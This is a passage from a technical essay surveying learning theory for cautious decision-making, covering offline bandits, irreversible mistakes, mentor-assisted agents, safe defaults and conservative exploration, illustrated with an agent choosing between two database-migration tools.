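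The reason is that the least-tried action determines the worst case. After six runs of B, an optimistic rule does badly if B is much worse than it looks, and a pessimistic rule does badly if B is better than its lower bound suggests. Over all possible pairs of tools with these numbers of runs, the two worst cases are about equally bad. In simulations with two options, each rule did best on half of the problems.

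Comparing rules problem by problem doesn't identify a best one either. Xiao and colleagues show that for any rule there is some problem on which it does far worse than another minimax-optimal rule, and the ratio between their losses increases without limit as the log grows. When an agent can learn from live trials, by contrast, a single rule can come close to the best long-run performance on every problem.

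Pessimism gains an advantage when there are many actions. A pessimistic rule needs only one good action with a long record, whereas an optimistic rule needs long records for all the actions worse than some good one, because an action with a short record can look better than it is. If there are ten actions and chance decides which five have long records, the pessimistic rule has the better guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, that figure falls to 50%.

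The criterion that clearly favours pessimism weights each problem by its difficulty. Xiao and colleagues measure difficulty as the smallest error anyone could achieve when estimating the best action's value from the log, if told which action it was. They divide a rule's loss by this error, so a rule can score well despite a large loss only when the log contains little information about the best action. On this measure the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the optimistic and neutral rules can be arbitrarily worse.

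Whether to accept this criterion depends on how likely the log is to cover the best tool well. It suits a company whose operators have mostly run good tools, because the best tool then probably has a long record. It is less suitable for the night agent if nobody ever gave B a fair trial, because B may be a good tool with little record, and the agent would not be faulted under this criterion for missing it.

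### From fixed data to live learning

Most deployed agents are between these two cases. They start with a log they did not choose and then keep acting. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) judges such an agent by its regret against both the best option and the policy that produced the log. The second comparison matters to a company that wants a new agent to do no worse than the old routine.

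For a single night, with 400 runs of A and six of B, their worst-case formulas for regret against the old routine give about 0.41 for the optimistic rule and 0.06 for the pessimistic one. Over 10,000 nights, the formulas for regret against the better tool give about 140 for optimism and 4,100 for pessimism. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between the rules is meaningful. Pessimism does badly over many nights because it may never correct an early mistake. A pessimistic agent that starts with A never runs B, so B's lower bound never changes.

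Their algorithm uses an exploration budget to switch between the two rules, an idea borrowed from conservative bandits, which must keep their total reward close to that of a safe option. The agent sets a benchmark slightly below the lower bound of its initial pessimistic choice. Each night it plays safe adds a small credit to the budget. It runs the optimistic choice only if the budget would stay positive under the worst plausible result of all its experiments, including tonight's. The calculation also counts the credits the agent could earn by playing safe on all the remaining nights, so it can experiment earlier when it has a longer future.

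A parameter α, unrelated to the α in the formula of Xiao and colleagues, sets the size of each credit. At zero the agent is always pessimistic, and at high values it behaves like UCB. Sentenac and colleagues got the best results with values between 0.1 and 1. For the two tools, with a 5% chance of error, α = 1 lets the agent try B tonight if it will run for at least three nights in all, while α = 0.1 requires at least 23. If the agent doesn't know how long it will run, it first guesses two rounds, then doubles the guess each time it runs past it. For many kinds of log, the algorithm does nearly as well as the better of the two rules by both standards.

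In *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026) extend the method to actions whose expected reward is a weighted sum of shared, measurable features. A run of one tool then provides evidence about similar tools, and the regret depends on the number of features instead of the number of tools. They also prove that the initial pessimistic choice falls short of the log's average reward by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the log grows. In their experiments, the algorithm did nearly as well as the better of the purely optimistic and purely pessimistic methods.

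Both algorithms assume that the log and the live rounds come from the same environment, as do Jin and colleagues' guarantees for fixed data. Some researchers have adapted optimistic methods to logs collected under different conditions, but pessimism alone does not protect against an unrepresentative log, such as B's 600 clean runs on small test files.

### The same interval, used differently

With the penalties above, A's success rate lies between about 0.78 and 0.92, and B's between 0.40 and 1. Given the same evidence, an optimist runs B because its upper bound is higher, and a pessimist runs A because its lower bound is higher. If B turns out to be poor, the optimist finds out and can switch back, but a pessimist who wrongly avoids B gets no evidence of the mistake. This favours optimism if the agent has enough nights left to use what it learns and can tolerate the failures. If the agent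 has only a fixed log and no later choices, it cannot learn from its errors, so optimism loses its main advantage.

The remaining condition is that errors can be repaired. Liaw and Plaut observe that bandit theory usually meets this condition by assuming bounded rewards, which limits the average loss from any one action, while theories of longer tasks often assume that the agent can always recover from a bad state. UCB1 does not account for whether a lost batch can be recovered. If it recorded only success or failure, it would make the same choices in version two as in version one, and if B's true rate were 60%, the agent would destroy about 29 batches before going back to A.

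## Learning theory when a mistake cannot be undone

If the night agent can learn about B only by running it, then in version two it must destroy some records to find out that B destroys them. A cleverer rule for choosing between the tools does not solve this problem. The agent needs something more, such as a person to ask or a safe way to do nothing.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the basic obstacle the *Heaven or Hell problem*. An agent faces two untried actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 every round, the other to a state that gives 0, and the agent can never leave either state.

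Suppose the agent picks the left-hand action with probability p. Over T rounds it loses about (1 − p)T on average if the left-hand action is the good one, and about pT if the right-hand action is. The larger of these is at least T/2, so every rule does badly in at least one of the two worlds. More rounds don't help, because the agent finds out which action is good only after it can no longer act on that knowledge.

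Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming the agent can recover from any mistake, for instance by returning to its starting point after each attempt. A less obvious way to avoid it is to judge the agent only by how well it does from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell counts as performing perfectly, because no action there earns any reward.

Even this lenient standard is dangerous, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected reward eventually approaches the best still available from its current position. If no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward for ever, any asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either end up destroyed or lose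 the ability to get itself destroyed.

The proof starts with an agent that has followed some course of action ten times and never does so again. Its observations are consistent with a world in which an eleventh attempt would bring maximal reward forever, and in that world the agent does badly. An agent that does well in every computable world therefore cannot stop after ten attempts, or after any other number. It must keep trying everything, including whatever might destroy it. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, fewer than one agent in a hundred survives 500 attempts.

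The agent avoids destruction only if destruction becomes unreachable. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a real-world agent that cannot get itself destroyed has usually lost many other abilities too. If the night agent lost its write access, it could no longer wipe the database, but it also couldn't move any records.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question, as an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

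An ordinary Bayesian agent may decide not to explore. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 at first but may switch permanently to 1 at an unknown time. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the switch never happens, and it values each round 10% less than the one before. An early try is worthwhile, but if the agent tries in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the switch never happens rises to 99%. The agent would then expect to lose more reward than it gained by trying again, so it permanently stops trying and may miss something good. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what thorough exploration leads to. A designer working on version two should probably accept the same trade-off and aim for a standard that the agent can reach safely, even if it never finds out whether B is the better tool.

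### A mentor and the worst plausible world

One such standard is a mentor's performance. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that can hand any choice to a mentor. They assume little about the environment, which may change over time and never present the same situation twice.

The agent starts with a list of *world-models*, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards follow from actions. It gives each one a probability and updates these by Bayes' theorem. At every step it takes world-models in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share β. It then follows the policy π that maximises

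min V_ν(π), taken over all world-models ν in that set.

V_ν(π) is the expected future reward of π if ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is the maxmin rule again, but evidence changes the set of world-models, because one that predicts badly loses probability and drops out.

Suppose the night agent thinks there is a 60% chance that B always works on live batches, a 30% chance that it fails on four in ten of them, and a 6% chance that it wipes the entire database. The other 4% is spread over stranger possibilities.

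| β | Possibilities the agent considers | Worst case if it runs B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B always works | No failures |
| 0.8 | B always works, or fails on 40% | Four failures in ten runs |
| 0.95 | B always works, fails on 40%, or wipes the database | Everything lost |

A very pessimistic agent would hardly explore, so it needs a reason to consult the mentor. At each step, as in Thompson sampling, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor choose if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Suppose the margin is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and the sampled mentor would achieve 0.9. The agent then lets the mentor choose with probability 20% if its own worst-case value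 is 0.5, and with probability 2.5% if it is 0.85.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that its chance of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that the agent's world-models are rich enough to detect, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

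1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the starting probability of the true world-model. The constant c comes from a hypothetical twin of that model, which agrees with it until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until E happens, the two predict every observation equally well, so the twin's probability remains a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the agent's set must include the twin. An action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The guarantee falls short of certainty because misleading observations could push both probabilities too low. For instance, the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten.

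The coffee robot was stuck because its hypotheses about the vase predicted the same data, so the data could not distinguish between them. Cohen and Hutter use this to the agent's advantage, since no amount of uneventful experience can rule out the hypothesis that E would be a disaster. The designers don't have to specify what E is.

They may need a lot of pessimism, though. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make the choices at first, so that the true world-model gains probability before the agent takes over. If that probability reached 90%, a β of 0.999955 would be enough for the same guarantee.

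In version two, the theorem protects the company only against losses that have never happened before. If nobody has ever wiped the whole database, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first. But A has already failed 60 times, so the theorem doesn't rule out losing another batch. If the administrator normally runs A, an agent that does only as well as she does may also destroy a batch about every seventh night. The theorem also doesn't distinguish good unprecedented events from bad ones. Nobody has run B on a live batch, so the agent will probably wait for the administrator to do it first, however good B is.

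The administrator only has to avoid causing the disaster herself. This is easier than recognising it in advance, because people avoid many dangerous sequences of commands by never thinking of them. The agent does more than copy her. In another example, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, for any value of β.

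The main drawback of Cohen and Hutter's ideal agent is that its calculations are intractable for any rich set of world-models. A designer could use a smaller set, but the proofs require it to include the true world-model. If none of the agent's world-models includes a memory limit, the agent will not consider one at any value of β. The performance results also describe only the long run and put no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

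*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves limits on an agent's regret and on how often it delegates to an adviser, assuming a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. The agent acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the adviser might take the same action. The adviser must never do anything that permanently lowers what the agent can earn, and must have some minimum chance of taking the best long-run action. If the agent looks about H rounds ahead, the limit on regret grows as H^¾ and the limit on delegations as H^¼. For 10,000 rounds, these are 1,000 and 10, before multiplying by constants that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

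Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, so the agent can end up much better than a mediocre adviser. The adviser must still meet demanding conditions in version two. If each lost batch counts as permanent damage, an administrator who runs A without first making a copy is unsuitable as an adviser. An administrator who never runs B is also unsuitable if B is the better tool.

A 2026 follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, allows several mentors. The agent yields to a mentor whenever it estimates that the best it can achieve is −1 or lower. It also follows mentors at random for stretches about as long as its planning horizon, because the benefits of a mentor's policy may appear only late. From all but about T^⅔ of the first T steps, the agent goes on to do about as well as the best mentor to which it gives any real weight. Ignoring constants, that means about 10,000 exceptions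 in the first million steps. The company could add B's developer as a second mentor, which would give the agent a way to learn about B that the administrator doesn't provide. But the developer would have to know how to run B without losing records.

### Similar cases and a mentor

A real agent cannot keep track of every possible world, but it may be able to tell whether tonight's file resembles one that the administrator has already dealt with. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use this ability in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these. A 99.9% chance each night leaves a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 nights. They therefore require the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's, and not just the average per round, to approach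 zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

Their main assumption is *local generalization*. If m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, and μ(s, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, then for any two situations s and s′,

| μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L × distance(s, s′),

where L is a constant. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what she would do in this one.

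This condition applies to the mentor's choices, so the tools themselves can change behavior abruptly. Suppose B works on every file up to 4 gigabytes and destroys anything larger. An administrator who always copies the file and then runs A satisfies the condition perfectly, because her action is equally good for every size. If she runs B up to 4 gigabytes and A above that, the condition holds only with a very large L. An agent that has seen her run B safely on a 3.9-gigabyte file could destroy a 4.1-gigabyte file by doing the same.

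Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. They say that a better description of the situation would put spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart. For B, the description could include whether the file fits in memory. But somebody has to know that memory matters, and nobody has checked whether it does for B.

Local generalization is also not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor on a vanishing share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. To rule this out, the mentor's policy must also belong to a known family of rules that a learner could predict with few mistakes. "Run B below some file size and A above it" is simple enough, provided that no adversary can choose sizes with unlimited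 precision around the cut-off.

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. The proof converts one problem into another in three steps, called *reductions*:

1. Start with a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and learns the right answer every round. Let it ask on only about k of the T rounds, at random. If the original makes at most R mistakes in k rounds, the new version makes at most RT/k in T rounds.
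2. Before acting on a prediction, the agent checks whether it has already seen the mentor take that action in a situation within distance ε of this one. If it hasn't, it asks. Each remaining mistake then adds at most Lε to the risk.
3. An agent that adds so little risk passes through nearly the same states as the mentor would, and so earns nearly the same reward. Its regret is at most T + 1 times the total extra risk left after step 2.

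A small threshold ε limits the harm from each mistake, but the agent then needs about 1/εⁿ questions to cover a space with n dimensions, one for each feature that describes a situation. With the values that Plaut and colleagues choose, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. This growth is *sublinear*, meaning slower than T, so the agent asks on a smaller and smaller share of nights as T increases.

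The share shrinks very slowly when there are many features:

| Features, n | Nights with a question, out of 10,000 | Nights with a question, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 46% | 32% |
| 20 | 80% | 72% |

These figures leave out the constants, so they show only how the bounds grow with n. Plaut and colleagues concede that the bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that a log of earlier cases would help. The night agent has such a log for A but none for B on live files, so it would have to ask the administrator about B.

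The agent must also measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a faultless detector of unfamiliar cases. Existing detectors fall well short of that. Plaut considers the algorithm unsuitable for practical use but values the result as support for the general approach of following a standard method most of the time and asking for help in unfamiliar situations.

### A safe default and no mentor

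The administrator may be asleep at three in the morning, but the agent can still leave the records where they are. Liaw and Plaut study what an agent can achieve with a safe default like this and no mentor. Their agent has already learned a policy that works in familiar situations. Each round, it either follows that policy (*commits*) or abstains and earns zero. Committing earns at most 1 but may lose any amount.

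They place the most familiar situation at the origin, where committing has a positive reward, and measure unfamiliarity by distance from it. The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution. For B, the origin could be a small test file, and the distance could be how much larger tonight's file is than that.

Two short proofs show where such an agent can and cannot succeed. Suppose first that very distant situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. This happens, for example, if the chance of a file more than R times the usual size is 1/R. Let the reward for committing at distance d be 1 − Ld. An agent that always commits in the first round then has an expected regret of at least

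L × (average distance) − 1,

which is infinite. Standard bandit methods start in just this way, by trying every option once. No real file is infinitely large, so the night agent's expected loss would be finite, but a few enormous files could account for most of it.

No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret in every setting. Suppose every situation lies at distance T, the number of rounds, and that two worlds are equally likely. Committing always earns 1 in the first world and 1 − LT in the second. If the agent ever commits, it has an even chance of losing LT − 1 on the first attempt, for an expected loss of (LT − 1)/2. If it never commits, it has an even chance of missing a gain of 1 in every round, for an expected loss of T/2. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, both come to about 500. Either way, expected regret grows in proportion to T.

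B may be in this position. If all the company's live batches are far larger than the six test files, the agent has no intermediate sizes on which to check whether B works on larger batches, so it can only avoid using B. If some live batches are small, the agent can try B on those first.

The algorithm by Liaw and Plaut formalises this. It draws a *trusted region* of radius ln T around the origin, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and tracks the average reward in each. Within a cube, it commits until the average, plus an allowance for chance and for variation inside the cube, falls below zero. It then abstains there permanently.

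The agent is thus pessimistic about distant situations and optimistic about nearby ones, where it keeps committing until the evidence proves harm. The radius limits how much it can lose through this optimism. Over 10,000 rounds the radius is about 9.2, so with L = 1 the loss from a mistake is at most about nine, which is serious but can be made up over that many rounds.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret grows no faster than

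(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ² describes the noise in the rewards and n is again the number of features. The first term covers mistakes inside the region, and the second covers gains that the agent misses by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of situations, both are sublinear.

The first term becomes very large as features are added. An agent that abstains every night has a regret of at most T, because its regret grows by at most 1 a night. With L + σ² and the omitted constant set to 1, the first term stays above T until about 24 million nights with one feature, and about 10²⁰ nights with two. The theorem gives only an upper limit on regret, so the algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not show that it beats doing nothing over any period the company cares about.

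The second term depends on how often extreme situations occur. If the chance of a distance beyond R is e^(−R), the total gain the agent misses is at most 1, however long it runs. If the chance is 1/R, the limit is T/ln T, which is about 11% of T when T is 10,000 nights and still 7% when T is a million. Liaw and Plaut call this the price of caution. A designer who knows how common extreme situations are can choose a better radius.

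Several of the assumptions may not hold in version two. Leaving the records alone is harmless only if the old database can hold them for another night. If B has a sharp memory limit, L must be very large, and even a short step from the origin could be ruinous. The agent also has to know L, which it cannot safely learn by experiment.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any single loss in their model stops being catastrophic if T is large enough. An agent can therefore destroy some batches and still have low regret, provided that enough good nights follow. If the company believes no number of good nights can make up for losing certain records, it needs a different guarantee.

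Other researchers also use a safe fallback but limit the damage differently. According to Liaw and Plaut, they generally assume that a single violation of the safety rule can do only limited harm, and that the fallback satisfies the rule by a known margin. The agent can then use up that margin on experiments, much as conservative bandits use up their budget. In version two, if the rule is that no batch may be lost, there is no margin.

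### Close calls

People often learn about disasters from near misses, and Plaut proposes this as another way for an agent to learn. In Plaut's example, a car comes within inches of a collision and isn't damaged, but the driver learns that something dangerous occurred. Similarly, B might finish a batch with 98% of the machine's memory in use. The log would record a success, but the memory use would be a strong warning about larger files.

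None of the results above uses such warnings. The assumption that similar situations have similar outcomes fits near misses badly, because a near miss and a crash are alike in everything but the outcome. How to model near misses is still an open problem. In the meantime, B's operators can record peak memory use alongside each success or failure, which would give the agent some evidence about the limit before it destroys a batch.

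## How fast caution should fall as experience grows

How many clean runs an agent should ask for before it relaxes about B depends mainly on how much harm a failure would do.

### Trial counts scaled to the stakes

Suppose a success gains 1, a failure loses k, and leaving the records alone gains nothing. A tool with failure rate f then gains (1 − f) − kf per run on average. This is positive only if f is below 1/(k + 1), which is about 1/k when k is large. By the rule of three, it takes about 3k runs with no failures to show at 95% confidence that f is that low.

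| Cost of a failure, k | Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Runs needed if one of them fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 32 | 51 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 302 | 478 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 2,998 | about 4,750 |

At one run a night, the clean runs would take about a month, ten months and eight years, respectively. A is not a viable alternative at these stakes, because its 15% failure rate is tolerable only if k is below about 5.7.

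An agent that goes by its average estimate of B's failure rate needs only a third as many runs. With a uniform prior, that average is 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, which drops below 1/(k + 1) once n reaches k. The larger count gives some protection against a prior that put B's failure rate too low.

All these runs must be representative, and the company should gather them where failures do little harm, for instance on full-size files of invented customers. If B failed at exactly the highest tolerable rate, 3k live runs would include about three failures, which would cancel out everything the successes gained. If no number of good nights could make up for a lost batch, k has no finite value and no number of runs is enough.

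### Four schedules

Several methods from the earlier sections relax an agent's caution over time, but they do not all relax the same thing.

| Schedule | What changes | 100 runs | 10,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bars | Margin around a tool's success rate | 14 points | 1.4 points | 0.14 points |
| Trusted region | Radius within which the agent will act | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
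| Mentor | Share of runs on which the agent asks | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| Conservative bandit | Successes by which the agent may trail A | 8.5 | 850 | 85,000 |

The error bars are 95% margins from Hoeffding's inequality. The region and mentor rows leave out constants, and the mentor row is calculated for situations that are each described by a single feature.

The error bars on an estimated failure rate shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so halving them takes four times as many runs. When no run has failed, the upper limit on the failure rate falls faster, as 3/n, so it halves when the number of runs doubles.

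The radius of Liaw and Plaut's trusted region depends on how many rounds the agent will run in total, not on how many it has completed. An agent that will run for 10,000 nights can therefore use a radius of 9.2 from the first night. Experience does affect when the agent asks the mentor for help, because it asks only about cases unlike those the mentor has already handled.

Conservative bandits let an agent explore only with gains it has already earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They require that, after every round t,

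total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀,

where μ₀ is the average reward of the default action and α is the shortfall the company will accept. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget.

If A is the default and α is 0.1, each run of A adds 0.085 to the budget. A run of B that earns nothing costs 0.765, so an agent that knows nothing about B must run A for nine nights to pay for one trial. If B's six clean runs had used live batches, its lower limit would be 0.40, as calculated earlier, and five nights would be enough. The agent also recalculates the value of its past runs of B whenever B's lower limit changes, so good results add to the budget. After about 40 clean runs, B's lower limit passes 0.765 and further trials no longer use up any budget. (The method's own error bars are wider, because they must hold in every round at once, so it would take longer.)

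A simpler plan is to run A until the budget could cover all future exploration, then explore freely. Wu and colleagues show that this plan multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀), about 12 here. Their method, which alternates between saving and exploring, adds only a fixed amount to the limit, and they prove that every method must add some such amount.

The budget protects a total, so it suits version one. In version two, it would let the agent destroy 8.5 more batches than A would in the first 100 nights. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also notes that in tasks with many steps, an agent that leaves its default policy may reach a state from which performance is hard to recover, even if it returns to the default.

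A newer method stays much closer to the default. In *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that their algorithm's expected shortfall against a trusted policy grows no faster than (ln T)². The algorithm relies heavily on the trusted policy at first and moves away from it as evidence for a better one accumulates. But it needs data on what every action would have earned in each round, including the actions it did not take. An investor has this data because share prices are public. The night agent could get it only by running both tools every night, one of them on a copy of the batch.

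### Whether ambiguity disappears with data

If an agent holds a range of probabilities, its caution also depends on whether that range narrows. Massimo Marinacci studied a favourable case in *Learning from Ambiguous Urns* (2002), where someone draws repeatedly from one urn of unknown composition and puts the ball back each time. Under fairly mild conditions, the ambiguity fades and the person eventually learns the odds.

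Suppose the agent considers every Beta prior that has the weight of ten runs, and B succeeds in 85% of its live runs.

| Live runs of B | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 77% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 85% |

The limit on the priors' weight matters because if the agent also considered priors with the weight of a billion runs, a thousand nights would barely move the ends of the range.

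Epstein and Schneider's *Learning Under Ambiguity* (2007) considers a less favourable case, in which the agent believes that each trial also depends on something poorly understood that changes between trials. The agent can learn whatever stays the same, but some ambiguity about the next trial may always remain.

Suppose B's success rate on any night is a fixed rate minus a loss of 0 to 10 percentage points, and nobody knows what determines the loss. If B averages 90% over thousands of nights, the fixed rate could still be anywhere from 90% to 100%, and tonight's rate anywhere from 80% to 100%. A maxmin agent would assume 80% and run B only if k is below 4, no matter how long the record grew. An agent that treated the nightly loss as ordinary chance would use 90% and run B if k is below 9.

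A similar floor appears when an agent estimates one situation from its neighbours. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) describes a method for an agent such as a Mars rover, which must judge how safe the ground is from measurements nearby. The margin of error has two parts. One comes from noise and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of measurements. The other is L × λ, where λ is the greatest distance at which a measurement still counts as nearby and L is how quickly safety can change with distance. More measurements don't reduce this second part while λ stays the same.

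If B's success rate can change by up to 5 points per gigabyte, and the agent pools all files within 1 gigabyte of tonight's, it needs a 5-point margin no matter how many files it has seen. Pooling only files within 0.2 gigabytes would cut the margin to 1 point but leave the agent with perhaps a fifth as many runs to learn from. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain data, the method by Murali and colleagues certified nearly three times as many safe locations as an established method, with no safety violations. Like Liaw and Plaut's method, it requires L in advance.

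### The value of waiting

Caution can also be worthwhile when better information is coming. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), independently analysed choices such as whether to build on wild land. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, so a developer who waits a year keeps a choice that building now would remove. Economists call the extra value of waiting *option value*, and a decision based only on today's expected outcomes omits it. Option value exists even for someone who is not averse to risk or ambiguity.

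Suppose moving a batch gains 10 and destroying it loses 100. The operators can test B on a full-size file tomorrow, which will show for certain whether B destroys such files. Waiting for the test loses 1.

| Chance that B destroys the batch | Average gain from running B tonight | Average gain from waiting for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.45 | 8.95 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 15% | −6.5 | 7.5 |

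If the chance of disaster is 5%, running B tonight is better than never moving the batch, but waiting for the test is better still. Running B tonight is the best choice only when that chance is below 1%. An agent that ignored the option to wait would run B at any chance below about 9%. In version one, where a failure does very little harm, the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

The argument depends on the information arriving whether or not the agent acts. If nobody runs the test, the agent loses time and learns nothing, so an agent that waits should ask someone to run it.

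### A fallback that the agent needs less and less

Researchers have also built working systems that reduce caution on a schedule. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts with a cautious policy learned from old data or a simulator. The agent has a budget for safety costs in each attempt at a task. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, it switches to the cautious policy immediately.

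The pessimistic estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty in the agent's model of the world. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 4, and it predicts using 3 more. With a penalty of 5, the total is 12, so the agent falls back. Once more data have reduced the penalty to 2, the total is 9 and the agent goes ahead. The agent therefore becomes less cautious in each situation separately, as it learns more about that situation.

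The agent explores more boldly inside its model, where a simulated attempt ends whenever the real agent would have to fall back on the cautious policy. An attempt that ends this way receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from that point, so the agent learns to look for routes that earn more without triggering the fallback. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent very probably stays within its safety budget throughout learning, and its regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts.

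SOOPER also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car started with a cautious policy from a simulator, then learned on the real track. Over five repetitions, it stayed within the safety limit throughout and eventually earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy. In simulation, SOOPER met the limits on all five tasks where the cautious policy had learned under different physical conditions.

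This is good evidence that an agent can safely relax its caution if it has a reliable fallback. But the proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every model the agent initially considers plausible. The limit also applies to the expected total harm per attempt, so it permits some harmful events. Finally, the agent gets a fresh start after each attempt. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem, and version two is an example of it.

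### Pessimism that rises with experience

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that, by one measure, becomes more pessimistic as data accumulate. At each update, the method finds a policy close to the current one that should perform worse, and uses it to compute the direction of improvement. This gives rare unsafe actions more influence on the update and rare successes less. A setting, δ, limits how much the worse policy can differ from the current one.

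Mani and colleagues show that this amounts to planning for a low percentile of the policy's possible performance. If n is the number of independent observations so far, the percentile is

Φ(−√(2nδ)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With δ fixed at 0.0001, their most common choice, the method plans for about the 33rd percentile after 1,000 observations and the 8th after 10,000. After 100,000 it plans for an outcome so bad that it has a chance of about four in a million.

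They want this for two reasons. Early in training, strong pessimism would stop the agent from exploring. Later, the usual alternative, which fixes the percentile and lets δ shrink as 1/n, may reduce caution too soon. Successive moments in a robot's training are much alike, so the number of steps greatly overstates how much the agent has learned. The agent may also have seen only some of the situations it could meet.

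That second reason suggests that the rise comes partly from how the steps are counted. If 100,000 steps contain only 1,000 steps' worth of independent information, the true percentile is still the 33rd. The paper is not entirely consistent about the direction, since its conclusion describes conservatism as relaxing while the agent learns.

The experiments do not show which schedule is better. Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to existing methods on four simulated robot tasks, and it improved safety, performance or both. But when they compared schedules, a fixed δ and a fixed percentile both beat the original method, and percentiles as different as the 1st and the 40th both worked well. Low pessimism early on is also acceptable only because a simulated robot can fall over thousands of times. In version two, the agent knows least about what it might destroy during its early runs.

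### Why some learners stay timid

Animals face the same problem when they meet something new. In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen et al. modelled the behaviour of 26 mice that found an unfamiliar object in a familiar arena. All the mice first approached it cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice became confident and later lost interest, five "intermediate" mice became confident and stayed interested, and nine "timid" mice never became confident.

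In the model, each mouse weighs its curiosity against the chance that a predator will notice it, and it lowers its estimate of that chance after every safe visit. How fast its caution falls depends on how firmly it held its first estimate. Suppose two mice both start at 20%, one with a Beta prior equivalent to 5 visits of evidence and the other with one equivalent to 100. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate has fallen to about 7%, and the second's to about 18%.

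Timid mice also make only short visits, so they learn little about whether longer ones are safe. Their curiosity fades before their fear does, and they stop collecting the evidence that would change their minds. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that nothing bad happened to these mice. The model predicts they would eventually become confident, but the experiment ended too soon to test this.

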